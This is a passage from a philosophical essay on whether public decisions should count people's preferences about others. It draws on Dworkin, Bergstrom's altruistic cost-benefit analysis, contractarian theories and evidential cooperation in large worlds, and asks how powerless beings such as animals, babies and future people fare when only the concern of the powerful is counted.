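Even an official who accepts Dworkin's argument may be unable to tell which preferences are external. Dworkin gives the example of publicly displayed pornography. Someone who dislikes passing obscene posters on the way to the grocer may just find them ugly there, as a person can like pink sunsets but not pink houses, or he may worry that constant exposure will make sex less special for him. These preferences are personal because they concern his own surroundings and experience. But he may also hate to be reminded of what his neighbours enjoy and, as Dworkin puts it, of what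 they "are getting away with".

Most people who object probably have several of these motives at once. Dworkin argues that more research would not help, because our words for motives are too crude to separate them. When someone wants to have a certain attitude to sex, and wants his children to share it, that wish is already part of his moral outlook, so we can't separate the moral part from ordinary taste.

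Dworkin thinks it would also be unfair for a government to ignore every preference that might contain some moral condemnation, because it would then ignore what people legitimately want for their own lives. He proposes that these mixed preferences may justify a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. So the government may not ban the private use of pornography, but it may limit where shops can sell it. He doesn't consider the inconvenience serious if customers have to travel no further than people buying stereo equipment, diamonds or second-hand books.

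This is a sensible compromise, but it requires officials to find out how badly a restriction would hurt the minority instead of why the majority wants it. It works less well when every option seriously harms somebody. A law school has to reject some applicants whatever it does, and an applicant who wants both a place and a white student body may not know how much each wish contributes to his support for segregation.

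### When concern cancels out

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate whether a public project is worth its cost. They commonly ask people how much they would pay for it and add up the answers. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Including or excluding this concern for others could therefore change whether many projects appear worth their cost.

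Bergstrom's example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who keep separate budgets and can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study, worth $100 to Alice, and a lounge, worth $100 to Bob. Neither would use the other's room, but each would pay $50 for the other to have it. If we count only what each would pay for their own room, the larger flat is worth an extra $200 and they should turn it down. If we include their concern for each other, it seems to be worth an extra $300 and they should take it.

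If they take the lounge and split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Because each puts a weight of one half on the other's welfare, each also counts the other's loss as a further $12.50, and so is $37.50 worse off in their own estimation. The figure of $300 was wrong because it included Alice's pleasure that Bob would have a lounge but not her regret that he would have to pay for it. Caring about someone's whole welfare makes his net gain or loss matter more to us, but it doesn't turn a loss into a gain.

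This may seem to conflict with the case of Ann, whose gain of 10 grew to 14 and beat Ben's 12. But there the official was choosing between two people, and nobody had to pay. Suppose instead that Ann's benefit is worth $10 to her and costs $12, which she and the two bystanders have to raise between them. If she pays *t* dollars, she gains 10 − *t*, and each bystander will contribute at most 0.2(10 − *t*). The most they can raise is

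*t* + 0.4(10 − *t*) = 4 + 0.6*t*,

which is never more than $10, because Ann will not pay more than that. So there is no way to share the cost that leaves all three better off, even though their concern and her own gain add up to $14.

The result has exceptions. If there were ten bystanders instead of two, they could pay $1.20 each and charge Ann nothing. Each would value Ann's $10 gain at $2, so everyone would be better off. But they would do better still to give her the $12 in cash. Bergstrom shows that any project that passes the test on private values alone can be financed to everyone's benefit, but that some projects that fail the test can be too. When everyone would welcome a transfer of money, a slightly wasteful project may look like an improvement if it comes with the transfer. He therefore starts from a situation in which no transfer would benefit everyone. Under some technical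 assumptions, private values are then enough to show whether a little more or a little less of a public good could make everyone better off.

### Caring only about somebody's safety

According to the published version of the paper (Bergstrom, 2006), the main condition for using private values is that people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. Much real concern doesn't meet this condition. For example, a father may want his adult son to buy a safer car and not care what else the son would have done with the money.

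Suppose a safety device is worth $10 to A and costs him $12. B puts a weight of 0.3 on A's safety, so the device is worth $3 to B, but he doesn't care how much money A has. A loses a net $2 and B gains $3, so the total is +$1 and the device passes the cost-benefit test. If B cared equally about everything that mattered to A, he would put the same weight on A's net loss of $2 and lose $0.60 himself. The total would be −$2.60, and the device would fail.

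B may also care about A's money, but less than about his safety. If he puts a weight of 0.15 on the money, the total is 10 × 1.3 − 12 × 1.15 = −$0.80. The device would pass only if it cost less than about $11.30, compared with $13 if B cared about safety alone and $10 if he cared equally about both. Bergstrom credits the economist Michael Jones-Lee with showing that when people's concern for others focuses on safety, the value should lie between the private one and the full altruistic one.

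Who pays for the device matters a good deal. If A has to buy it for $12, he loses $2 so that B can feel better about him, and he may reasonably resent it. If B contributes $2.50, each of them gains 50 cents. The net gain is $1 either way, but B's concern for A benefits A only in the second case.

Economists still disagree about whether to leave out people's concern for others. Bergstrom reports that Paul Milgrom would add up only private values, while Michael Hanemann replies that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. A survey can avoid part of the difficulty by telling people how everyone would share the cost. People asked what a 10% increase in whooping cranes is worth to them might name the sum they would give if the cranes depended on them alone, or the largest tax they would accept for themselves and others like them. Bergstrom thinks the tax is the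 right figure. A person's wish for more cranes can count even if she never expects to see one, because it isn't a wish about another taxpayer's welfare.

Later work tries to bring people's concern for each other back in without repeating Alice and Bob's mistake. *Citizen preferences and BCA* proposes asking what people would pay from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society they will occupy. It argues that the answers will properly include altruism and views about distribution, while giving each person's preference equal weight. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies* compares this approach, which it calls a citizen frame, with two ways of asking people as consumers. Leaving out altruism may override what people want, but including it may produce values that do not fit the cost-benefit test. Two laboratory experiments supported the paper's theoretical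 results.

The veil should reduce favouritism towards one's own position, but its effect on prejudice is less clear. A man who despises a minority can still despise it when he doesn't know how rich he will be. He would have to reconsider only if the veil also hid whether he would belong to that minority.

### Counting everything

The simplest policy is to count every preference and accept the consequences. The philosopher R. M. Hare conceded that if the Nazis' desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, a utilitarian would have to satisfy it. But he thought that no actual Nazis had such intense desires, and that our moral intuitions are not suited to fantastic cases.

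Chang replies that the desires need not be especially intense if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. In the formula, 2,000 people with a very mild dislike of Ben were likewise enough to turn his suffering into a gain. Chang adds that there are more ordinary cases, such as an immigration restriction whose other costs and benefits are nearly equal. A government that counts xenophobia as a reason may then adopt the restriction for the sake of the xenophobes.

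The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have a better argument for counting all preferences. It rests on the weak Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it. They argue that anyone who judges policies by something other than people's overall utility will sometimes have to choose an outcome that everyone likes less.

Sen had already found such a case. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude doesn't want to read it but would be even more upset if the lewd man enjoyed it. The lewd man would like to read it but would enjoy the prude's embarrassment even more. With invented numbers, their preferences might look like this:

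| Who reads the book | Prude, personal only | Prude, everything | Lewd man, personal only | Lewd man, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lewd man | 0 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| The prude | −2 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

If we count only personal preferences, the lewd man should read the book, because that gives the highest total. But both men would rather the prude read it, since the prude then gets −2 instead of −5 and the lewd man gets 5 instead of 2. An official who ignores their preferences about each other therefore picks an outcome that both men like less than an available alternative.

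Chang adopts a solution from Gibbard. Each man has a right to decide what he reads, and the official ignores any wish to interfere with that, but the two are free to trade their rights. If they agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man will not, each has put his external preference above his personal one, and nobody has imposed anything on anyone else. Sen objects that the lewd man could hardly make sure that the prude really read it. Chang answers that this is a practical difficulty and doesn't show that the trade would be bad. He seems to be right, so the answer to Kaplow and Shavell is that officials can ignore external preferences when people disagree and still respect them when everybody would be content to act on them.

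### Excluding hatred, or love as well

Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up people's preferences. As Chang explains, Harsanyi thought that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. On this view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but his spiteful preferences shouldn't count in social decisions.

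This deals with the Nazi but not with Sarah's admirers, who wish nobody any harm. Chang imagines a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. If many people are like him, black people can lose nearly as much as they would to open hostility. We can see this by comparing the two bystanders who favour Ann with two others who are indifferent to her but put a weight of −0.2 each on Ben:

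| Policy | Bystanders favour Ann | Bystanders dislike Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | Ann wins, 14 to 12 | Ann wins, 10 to 7.2 |
| Exclude hostile preferences | Ann wins, 14 to 12 | Ben wins, 12 to 10 |
| Exclude all external preferences | Ben wins, 12 to 10 | Ben wins, 12 to 10 |

A defender of Harsanyi's original policy could reply that affection is good and malice is not, so there is no reason to treat them alike. That is true of the people who have these feelings, but Ben still loses because he has no admirers. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences. He had also admitted, in his essay in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Envy shows why they need one, because an official may find it hard to distinguish a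 poor man's envy of the rich from his sense that they have treated him unfairly.

In their introduction, Sen and Williams mention the possibility of giving external preferences less weight than personal ones without excluding them. Chang points out that this would only change how many Nazis it takes for their hostile preferences to prevail. If officials discount hostility by 90%, it will take the mild dislike of 10,000 people, rather than 1,000, to cancel Ben's gain.

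Excluding all external preferences also creates problems. Dworkin was willing to ignore even some preferences about one's own life, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would see the ascetic's simple habits as a distortion and try to make him consume more, and would want environmentalists to spend less time recycling. Kaplow and Shavell add the case of a singer who performs because she enjoys pleasing an audience and would not do it for the fee alone. If her enjoyment doesn't count, the planner should stop her from performing.

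Chang would count people's moral and altruistic reasons when they concern how to live their own lives, and exclude them only when people want to impose them on others. This lets the ascetic live simply and the singer sing. It looks like the right amendment, though it makes the boundary of a person's own life even more important. Chang remarks that Dworkin never says exactly what counts as a good that someone gets. If satisfying an external preference counts as a good, every external preference becomes a personal one.

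Grief is a hard case for any such boundary. If Ann dies, her children will suffer, and a decent official would surely count their suffering. But bigots may also suffer when a minority family moves in next door, and Dworkin doesn't want officials to count that. Chang cites Bernard Williams's principle that officials should ignore pain people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This rightly excludes the bigots' distress, which depends on thinking their neighbours are worth less, but not the children's grief, which doesn't depend on any such belief. Someone must still decide which views are irrational.

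Dworkin would protect people from external preferences by giving them rights, which override what the majority wants. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* warns that his argument could justify so many rights against other people's pursuit of their own ends that the idea of a right would become trivial. Dworkin could reply that most of these rights would come from a single one, people's right not to lose out because others think less of them or care less about them.

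### Would the majority accept it?

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin calls excluding certain preferences "laundering". Laundering restricts which preferences go into a decision, whereas constitutional rights restrict which outcomes a majority can bring about. Chang explains that Goodin looks for reasons to launder preferences in the process of social decision itself. If we add up preferences because we respect people, we already have a reason not to count some of their preferences.

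Dworkin doubted that this could work in a democracy, because voters will replace a legislator who ignores their external preferences. Goodin answers that he only asks legislators not to voice such preferences in the chamber, and that they can still vote as their constituents want. This makes the proposal more realistic but also much weaker, since a prejudiced majority can still win a vote without voicing its prejudice. The proposal could still have some effect, because a legislator who has to give another reason for a discriminatory law may find that he doesn't have one.

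Goodin also points out that rights face the same problem, because a determined majority can amend a constitution. Any protection against the majority ultimately depends on the majority's willingness to accept it. He thinks people often do accept it because they expect others to hold back in return. A member of a small church may tolerate a sect he dislikes, knowing he might one day need the same tolerance himself.

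This bargain leaves out what Goodin calls "persistent minorities", because the majority can be sure it will never need their forbearance. If the majority protects them anyway, he concludes, it must be because its members have come to accept a moral principle that requires them to do so.

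## What weight do powerless beings get when only the powerful are counted?

The persistent minorities that Goodin describes have little to offer the majority, but they can still vote, spend money and refuse to work. A pig, a newborn baby and somebody who will be born in 200 years are powerless beings, meaning that they can fare well or badly but cannot vote, pay, bargain or retaliate.

### Money, ballots and leverage

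In a market, people's preferences count in proportion to what they will pay to satisfy them. In an election, every ballot has the same weight, whether the voter mildly prefers one side or desperately needs it to win. In a bargain, people's influence depends on what they can offer or threaten. A poor person may do better in an election than in a market, and a small group of surgeons may do better in a bargain than in an election. But a being with no money, ballot or leverage has no weight in any of them, so its welfare affects the result only if some participant cares about it.

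Tomasik asks how we could compare different beings' preferences. An economist might measure them all by willingness to pay, which gives the most weight to the rich. A political realist might give each being the share it could win in negotiation. Animals, babies and people not yet born could win nothing, so they would count only "via the caring of those who have power now".

He illustrates the problem with a billionaire who feels nothing for a homeless girl he passes in the cold. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They call it a potential Pareto improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Buying the girl a winter coat is neither, because the billionaire would lose a little money and she has nothing to repay him with. If he cared about her enough to want to buy the coat, it would be a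 Pareto improvement. So whether buying the coat counts as an improvement depends on how he feels about her, however cold she is.

### A farming practice

Suppose a farming practice harms animals by 10 but makes food cheaper, which is worth 1 each to Ann and Ben. If neither Ann nor Ben cares about the animals, the practice goes ahead.

Now suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.3 on the animals' welfare. Her own result from the practice is

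1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.

Ben still gains 1, so Ann can pay him 1.5 to stop. He then has 1.5 instead of 1, she loses 1.5 instead of 2, and the animals are spared. But if Ann's weight is only 0.15, her result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. She will pay at most 0.5, Ben wants at least 1, and the practice continues. Giving Ann a veto wouldn't help the animals, because Ben could pay her 0.75 to withdraw it, and both would be better off than if she used it.

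If Ann and Ben put weights of *a* and *b* on the animals, their joint result is

2 − 10(*a* + *b*),

which is negative only if their joint concern, *a* + *b*, is more than 0.2. The animals' weight consists entirely of the concern they receive, with nothing added for their own welfare. If we count their welfare equally with Ann's and Ben's, the total is 2 − 10 = −8, and the practice is wrong whatever anyone feels about it.

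The threshold of 0.2 is the people's gain divided by the animals' loss, so it takes less concern to stop a practice that does great harm for little benefit. If the animals lost 200, a joint concern of just over 0.01 would be enough. This helps the animals only if the people who care can also pay. If Ann puts a weight of 0.3 on the animals but has only 0.5 to spare, she cannot buy Ben out.

A vote can give a different result from a bargain. Suppose five people each gain 1 from the practice and the animals still lose 10. A person votes against the practice if the weight she gives the animals is above 0.1, and a higher weight doesn't make her vote count for more.

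| Concern for the animals | Bargain with payments | Majority vote | Animals counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0.6, four at 0 | Stops: she loses 5 and can pay the others, who gain 4 between them | Continues, 4 to 1 | Stops: 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Three people at 0.11, two at 0 | Continues: the three lose 0.3 between them and the others gain 2 | Stops, 3 to 2 | Stops |
| All five at 0.05 | Continues: everyone gains 0.5 | Continues, 5 to 0 | Stops |

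Bargaining favours the animals when a few people care a great deal, and voting favours them when a majority cares just enough to vote for them. If everybody cares only a little, which may be the most common situation, the animals lose under both.

Dworkin wanted officials to ignore external preferences so that nobody would get less because others didn't care about them. If an official applies this rule to Ann and Ben and counts nobody else, he ignores Ann's concern, which was the only thing that counted in the animals' favour. The total goes back to +2, and the practice continues. Dworkin could answer that Ann is free to argue that the animals' suffering is a reason to stop, since he objects only to treating her wish as the reason. But her argument can succeed only if the official is willing to count the animals themselves. If he does, the practice fails by 8 even without her concern, so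 he can safely ignore it.

### Power or equality

Tomasik compares the choice between these ways of counting to economists' distinction between efficiency and distributive justice. Trade can lead to an efficient result from any starting point, but people who start with almost nothing end up with very little. He quotes Thucydides's history, in which an Athenian tells the people of Melos, a weaker island, that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

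Most of us feel that power should not decide whose interests matter, but weighting by power has one advantage, which is that we can find out how much Ann will pay without measuring a pig's suffering. Counting everyone's interests equally requires a common scale, and the figure of 10 for the animals was based on an assumed one.

One scale gives every being 0 for its worst possible outcome and 100 for its best. Tomasik objects with the example of an agent whose only two possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies and eating 63. The last cookie would move this agent from 0 to 100, the same difference as between a fulfilling life and days of torture for somebody else. He would therefore weight preferences by their intensity, although no instrument measures intensity across different kinds of mind. It is also unclear which beings to include. Plants and bacteria might outweigh everyone else if every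 organism counts equally, and giving bigger brains more weight requires deciding how much more.

Accepting whatever bargain people reach would abandon huge numbers of animals and future people unless somebody powerful happened to care about them. Tomasik resists it for this reason, though he is tempted because, given these difficulties, it seems to be the one result that isn't arbitrary. The result also depends on what each party starts with. Who starts with what is a fact, but that doesn't justify the result, and the dispute is often about who should have what.

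One argument for equality is that we would forbid the farming practice behind a veil of ignorance that gave us the same chance of being Ann, Ben or any of the animals. Tomasik is sympathetic but points out that the argument is circular, because equal chances already give each being equal weight. We could instead imagine a lottery in which our chance of becoming each being was proportional to its brain size or its power, or a lottery between Ann and Ben alone, in which case we would keep the practice.

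The choice of whom to count can also settle a moral disagreement in advance. Tomasik thinks that wild animals would probably be better off in the long run if there were less plant growth to support them, because so many of them suffer. Conservationists reply that the value of untouched nature outweighs this suffering. If we count only the people in the dispute, a compromise lies between the two views. But Tomasik expects that the preferences of animals eaten alive would overwhelm those of the conservationists if we counted the animals too.

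Tomasik admits that the conservationists would call this method biased in his favour. They have a point, because the animals can't tell us whether they would rather have lived, and his estimate of what they want supports his own side. But leaving the animals out is also an estimate, since it gives their preferences zero weight.

### A contract between people who don't care about each other

Some philosophers think morality is a kind of bargain. According to contractarianism, a moral rule is justified if rational, self-interested people would agree to it because each expects to do better with the rule than without it. In *Applied ethics*, Eggers (2017) discusses three versions of this view, by Hobbes, Gauthier and the German philosopher Peter Stemmer.

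Gauthier assumes that the people making the agreement are non-tuistic, so they take no interest in the interests of those they deal with. He doesn't claim that real people are like this. Eggers finds two possible reasons for the assumption:

- **Wide appeal.** People dispute whether anyone is truly altruistic, but nobody denies that people look after themselves. If even the selfish have reason to accept a morality, it seems that everyone does, and that people who love others will find its demands easier to bear.
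- **A predictable result.** If all the parties want the same basic things, such as safety, they will simply agree to protect those things. Once they also have different concerns for others, we can't work out what they would agree to without finding out how many people care about what.

Eggers thinks the first reason rests on a fallacy, because people with wider interests may not agree to the rules that selfish people would choose. For example, if neither Ann nor Ben cares about animals, they will agree to allow the farming practice. But if Ann puts a weight of 0.3 on the animals, that rule leaves her worse off by 2, and she has good reason to reject it. The second reason seems better, but it is one of convenience, since being easier to predict doesn't make the selfish agreement the right one.

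Non-tuism alone would not exclude Ann's concern for the animals, since she is bargaining with Ben and not with them. To keep it out of the agreement, a contractarian has to make the stronger assumption that the parties have no other-regarding preferences at all. Eggers reads Gauthier's argument as relying on this assumption, although he notes that Gauthier acknowledged in 1988 that other-regarding interests would be compatible with his general method.

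Gauthier accepts that his theory excludes animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities, who he writes fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Stemmer also excludes animals, along with seriously disabled people and future generations, and gives children only partial protection. Hobbes went further, observing that people have no need to make terms with a lion or a bear because it may be stronger than one man but not than men acting together. He also left a mother free to nourish or abandon her newborn child, unless the sovereign made a law against abandoning it.

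### Big and Little

Carlsmith criticises Gauthier with a story about two men, Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so if they cooperate, both get two. But Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he does better by burning Little than by cooperating, and Gauthier's morality does not require him to spare Little.

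The less Little can offer, the less it takes for Big to burn him. If cooperation would bring Big only 1.1 happy days, he will burn Little for 1.2. If Little can offer nothing, his suffering has no weight against anything Big might enjoy.

Gauthier does restrict what people may do before they bargain. Under his "Lockean proviso", adapted from John Locke, they may not make others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. But as Carlsmith understands it, the proviso applies only between people who intend to cooperate, and Big does not intend to.

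Gauthier can't protect Little by saying that Big would have promised to spare him if he hadn't known which of them he would be, because Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Carlsmith also doubts that such imaginary promises bind anyone. If an eccentric offered you ten million dollars to become the sort of person who tears out some hair on hearing "Eureka!", it might be rational to accept. But if he never made the offer, you have no reason to tear out your hair now. To protect Little, we would need to explain why this promise matters when so many other promises Big would have made do not.

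Little's standing also depends on how well he can detect lies. Big must keep his word to people who would otherwise detect his dishonesty and refuse to deal with him. A better liar can treat more people as prey. Carlsmith finds it strange that owning a lie detector should raise someone's moral status.

Carlsmith also objects that if a selfish man beats up someone sleeping in an alley, Gauthier can call this a mistake only because the attacker has indirectly acted against his own interests. On Gauthier's view, the pain matters only because the victim would have bargained to avoid it. Carlsmith once thought this objection nearly decisive but has become more sympathetic to Gauthier. Anyone who thinks our reasons depend on what we care about will struggle to explain why a man who cares about nobody should leave the sleeper alone. Gauthier at least tries to give that man a reason, and he can allow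 everyone else to act out of kindness.

This is a fair defence of the project, but it doesn't help Little. Carlsmith suggests we might call what Gauthier describes "cooperation". That seems a better name for rules under which a person can lose all protection by becoming too ill to be useful.

### Can the contract protect those who cannot sign it?

Eggers thinks critics often blame the wrong feature of contractarianism when they say that animals and babies fall outside the contract because they can't agree to anything. The agreement is hypothetical, and no adult has signed it either. We can ask what a baby would accept if it could choose, just as utilitarians have to ask what it would want.

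The obstacle for powerless beings is what Stemmer calls the power condition. People have a reason to limit their own freedom for a being's sake only if it could otherwise harm them or could give them something they can't easily get without its cooperation. A baby might fail this condition because it can't offer or threaten anything, but not because it can't speak.

Some apparently powerless beings have something to offer. A horse treats people differently depending on whether they feed it well, and its owner may value its trust. Nobody can get affection by force, so horse and owner each have a reason to treat the other well, even though the horse has no concept of a moral rule. Eggers thinks we can reconstruct this relationship as a hypothetical agreement. Small children and many disabled people can take part in similar relationships.

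But this reply protects a being only from those who want its affection. A horse's trust gives its owner, but not a stranger, a reason to be gentle. The reply does even less for a pig on a farm, because people can take its meat without its cooperation.

Another reply gives powerless beings a lesser standing. In *The Grounds of Moral Judgement* (1967), the philosopher G. R. Grice concedes that children under ten have too little bargaining power to acquire fundamental rights of their own. But many adults care about children, so the agreement will include rules about how to treat them, which protect children through rights held by the adults.

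Stemmer doubts that this protects anyone much, because he thinks the agreement can include only interests that all the parties share. Not everyone cares about animals. As for children, he thinks we can assume only that everyone wants a next generation to take over one day, and that wouldn't rule out hurting or killing some of them.

Eggers answers with the example of a man who wants his neighbour's cherries while the neighbour wants his pears. They have good reason to trade even though they want different things. In the same way, people who care about animals can make a deal with people who don't by offering them something else they want, as Ann did when she paid Ben.

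The deal could fail if the indifferent people wanted nothing that the others could give them. Eggers thinks this would require two unlikely conditions. First, everybody would have to want the basic things equally strongly, leaving no room to trade. Second, there would have to be so many indifferent people that the others couldn't manage without them. If there were fewer, those who care would be strong enough to make and enforce an agreement among themselves.

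He seems to be right that contractarians can include powerless beings in this way. But their standing remains unequal, which has practical effects. Suppose Ann has a right to stop the farming practice, which makes her worse off by 2 because she cares about the animals. If the practice becomes worth 3 to Ben, he can pay her 2.5 to give up her right. Both gain 0.5, the animals lose 10 again, and nobody has broken the agreement. If the animals had held the right themselves, Ann could not have sold it. Their protection also depends on how reliable her concern is, since she may leave the burden to other people or misjudge what animals need.

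The philosopher Shane Courtland has tried to justify protecting the weak without assuming that anybody cares about them. He argues that selfish people need to develop cooperative dispositions, since others will not trust them otherwise. Tormenting a cat shows that a man lacks these dispositions, so he has a selfish reason not to do it. Courtland remarks that few of us would let such a man sleep in our house, and cites evidence that violence towards animals goes together with violence towards people.

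Eggers replies that we might refuse a bed to a man who torments cats and still do business with him. He also points out that the evidence linking cruelty to broken promises comes from people who grew up with a morality that condemns cruelty. Among people who had never learned that cats matter, whether a man torments them might be unrelated to whether he keeps his promises. Courtland would need to show that the link holds there too, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect the evidence.

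### Agents who will never meet

Big has no reason to spare Little because Little can't reward or punish him. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that agents can have a reason to help each other even when they can never interact.

He starts from a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who care only about their own money get the same letter and must reply without talking to one another. Anyone who answers "C" gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers "D" gets $5. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by answering "D". But if they all reason this way, they get $5 each, when they could have had 19 × $2 = $38 each by all answering "C".

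The letter also tells them that they think alike about problems of this kind. Someone who answers "C" therefore has evidence that the others will too, although her answer doesn't cause theirs. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality". Some decision theorists reject it, saying she should consider only what her answer causes.

Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. He imagines an agent who cares only about suffering and has removed nearly all of it from her part of the universe. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or create a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. A distant agent who cares about art has filled her own world with it but neglected people in wars and animals in the wild. She could help them while giving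 up little of what she values. If the first agent creates the society, she gets evidence that the second will help those people and animals.

To see how far this reasoning goes, suppose *n* agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce a benefit *s* for her own values, or a benefit *h* for each of *k* agents chosen at random. If they all help others, each agent has a chance of *k*/*n* of being among the beneficiaries of any one choice. There are *n* choices, so she can expect

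*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh*.

She does better by helping if *kh* > *s*. With *k* = 1, she should help a stranger's values whenever she can do more for them than for her own.

### Whose values enter the compromise?

Oesterheld concludes that all these agents should act on the same compromise, a weighted sum of their utility functions:

*U** = *λ*₁*U*₁ + *λ*₂*U*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*U*ₙ.

He argues for impartial weights because if an agent favoured her own values, the others would probably do the same, and they would all miss some gains from trade. He wants the weights to give every cooperator the same gain from the compromise. This is a kind of equality, but it doesn't count everyone's welfare equally, because agents who gain the same amount can still start and finish with very different levels of welfare.

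The sum includes agents who reason in this way and whose choices correlate with ours. They must also care about what happens in our part of the universe, or nothing we do could benefit them. But they don't need to be able to repay us. Oesterheld imagines an advanced civilisation that meets a primitive one with very weak defences. Advisers to the advanced civilisation's leader recommend destroying the primitive one and taking its resources. He thinks the leader has a reason to refuse, since a still stronger civilisation may be deciding in the same way what to do with hers.

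This gives the weak more than Gauthier does, because Little could count even if he had nothing to offer. But a civilisation that knew it was the strongest would have nobody to fear, and Oesterheld accepts that it would have no such reason to be friendly unless it had committed itself in advance or followed a decision theory that ignores what it has since learned.

Future people are an awkward case. In another of Oesterheld's games, players stand in a line, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person before them, much as later generations can't repay earlier ones. If the players don't know their places in the line, each has reason to give, because her giving suggests that the person before her gave too. But we already know a good deal about how earlier generations treated us, so our own generosity gives us little new evidence about theirs.

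Animals and babies do not reason about correlated choices at all, so they have no term of their own in the sum. Oesterheld holds that helping others brings the superrational benefit only if they are superrational cooperators. The suffering people and animals in his example get help because a distant agent dislikes their suffering. If each cooperator *i* puts a weight *a*ᵢ on an animal's welfare, the animal's weight in the compromise is

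*λ*₁*a*₁ + *λ*₂*a*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*a*ₙ.

The compromise could still help animals that nobody nearby cares about. Suppose it gives equal weight to Ann, Ben and eight distant agents. Ann and Ben care nothing for the animals, but the distant agents each put a weight of 0.05 on them. The farming practice is worth 2 to Ann and Ben together, while the distant agents lose 8 × 0.05 × 10 = 4, so the compromise forbids it. If the distant agents are indifferent, the practice continues. The compromise therefore counts the concern of many more agents than an ordinary bargain does, but the animals' protection still depends on that concern.

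### Does the idea guide action?

Anyone who wants to act on this compromise has to guess what unknown agents want and how they will combine their wishes with ours. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which agents must choose a compromise while uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Solutions to bargaining problems often depend on what each side could get without a deal. If the distant agents use such a solution, those who control more resources may get more of what they want, and power will again affect the result.

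DiGiovanni (2025) raises a more basic doubt in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He thinks agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He thinks this problem affects humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too.

Suppose a million distant agents share your values and a million have different ones. Each can produce 1 unit of value for her own group's values or 10 for the other group's. If you decide to help the other group, you should expect more agents in both groups to help the group they don't belong to. Say your decision raises the chance of this by 50 percentage points for each agent who shares your values. Your values then lose 500,000 units, because 500,000 more of those agents are helping the other group instead.

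If the chance also rises by 50 points in the other group, your values gain 500,000 × 10 = 5 million, and cooperation is well worth it. If it rises by only 2 points, they gain 200,000, which doesn't cover the loss. You should help only if the rise is above 5 points. Weak correlation with strangers doesn't defeat the argument by itself, since there may be very many strangers. The argument fails if your correlation with your allies exceeds your correlation with strangers by more than the gains from trade can make up for.

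It is hard to say how large the difference is. Two agents with different values might reason about cooperation in the same way, as Oesterheld's argument requires. Or their values might affect whether they find the reasoning persuasive, and then our choice to cooperate would be evidence mostly about what agents who share our values will do. If DiGiovanni is right, Ann and Ben should expect their decision about the farm to correlate mainly with the decisions of other people who don't care about animals. The concern of the eight distant agents would then give them little reason to stop.

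## How well does other people's concern protect powerless beings?

Most people wish animals, babies and future generations at least a little good. In the farming example, Ann's concern saved the animals because she cared a lot, had money to spare and knew what was happening to them. Weaker concern, or concern for the wrong thing, may do nothing for powerless beings, and some people wish them harm.

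Lawmakers can also have somebody represent a powerless being. They can give it legal standing, so that a person can go to court on its behalf when others harm it, or appoint a guardian to act in its interests. Another option is to write a duty to protect it into the constitution, where an ordinary majority cannot remove it. The being's welfare then counts in a court or public office even if nobody there is fond of it. But people have to create, fund and keep these protections, so the protections may depend on concern too.

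### A dollar for the hens

Suppose 1,000 people each put a weight of 0.01 on the welfare of some hens, and every dollar spent on better barns benefits the hens by 50. If one person gives a dollar, the benefit to the hens is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to her, which is less than the dollar. So she keeps it, and so does everybody else. But if they all gave a dollar, the hens would gain 50,000, which would be worth 500 to each person, far more than the dollar each gave.

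Telling them this does not help. If the other 999 people give, someone who also gives ends up with 500 − 1 = 499, while someone who keeps her dollar ends up with 499.5. Economists call this the free-rider problem. *Culture and language as public goods* (2020) quotes David Hume's 1739 description of it. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought it "very difficult, and indeed impossible" for a thousand people to make such an agreement.

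In general, if *n* people each put a weight *k* on beings who gain *b* from every dollar, then

giving alone is worthwhile if *kb* > 1;
giving together is worthwhile if *nkb* > 1.

For the hens, the gap runs from a weight of 0.00002 to 0.02. If people decide separately, a weight of 0.019 helps the hens no more than a weight of zero.

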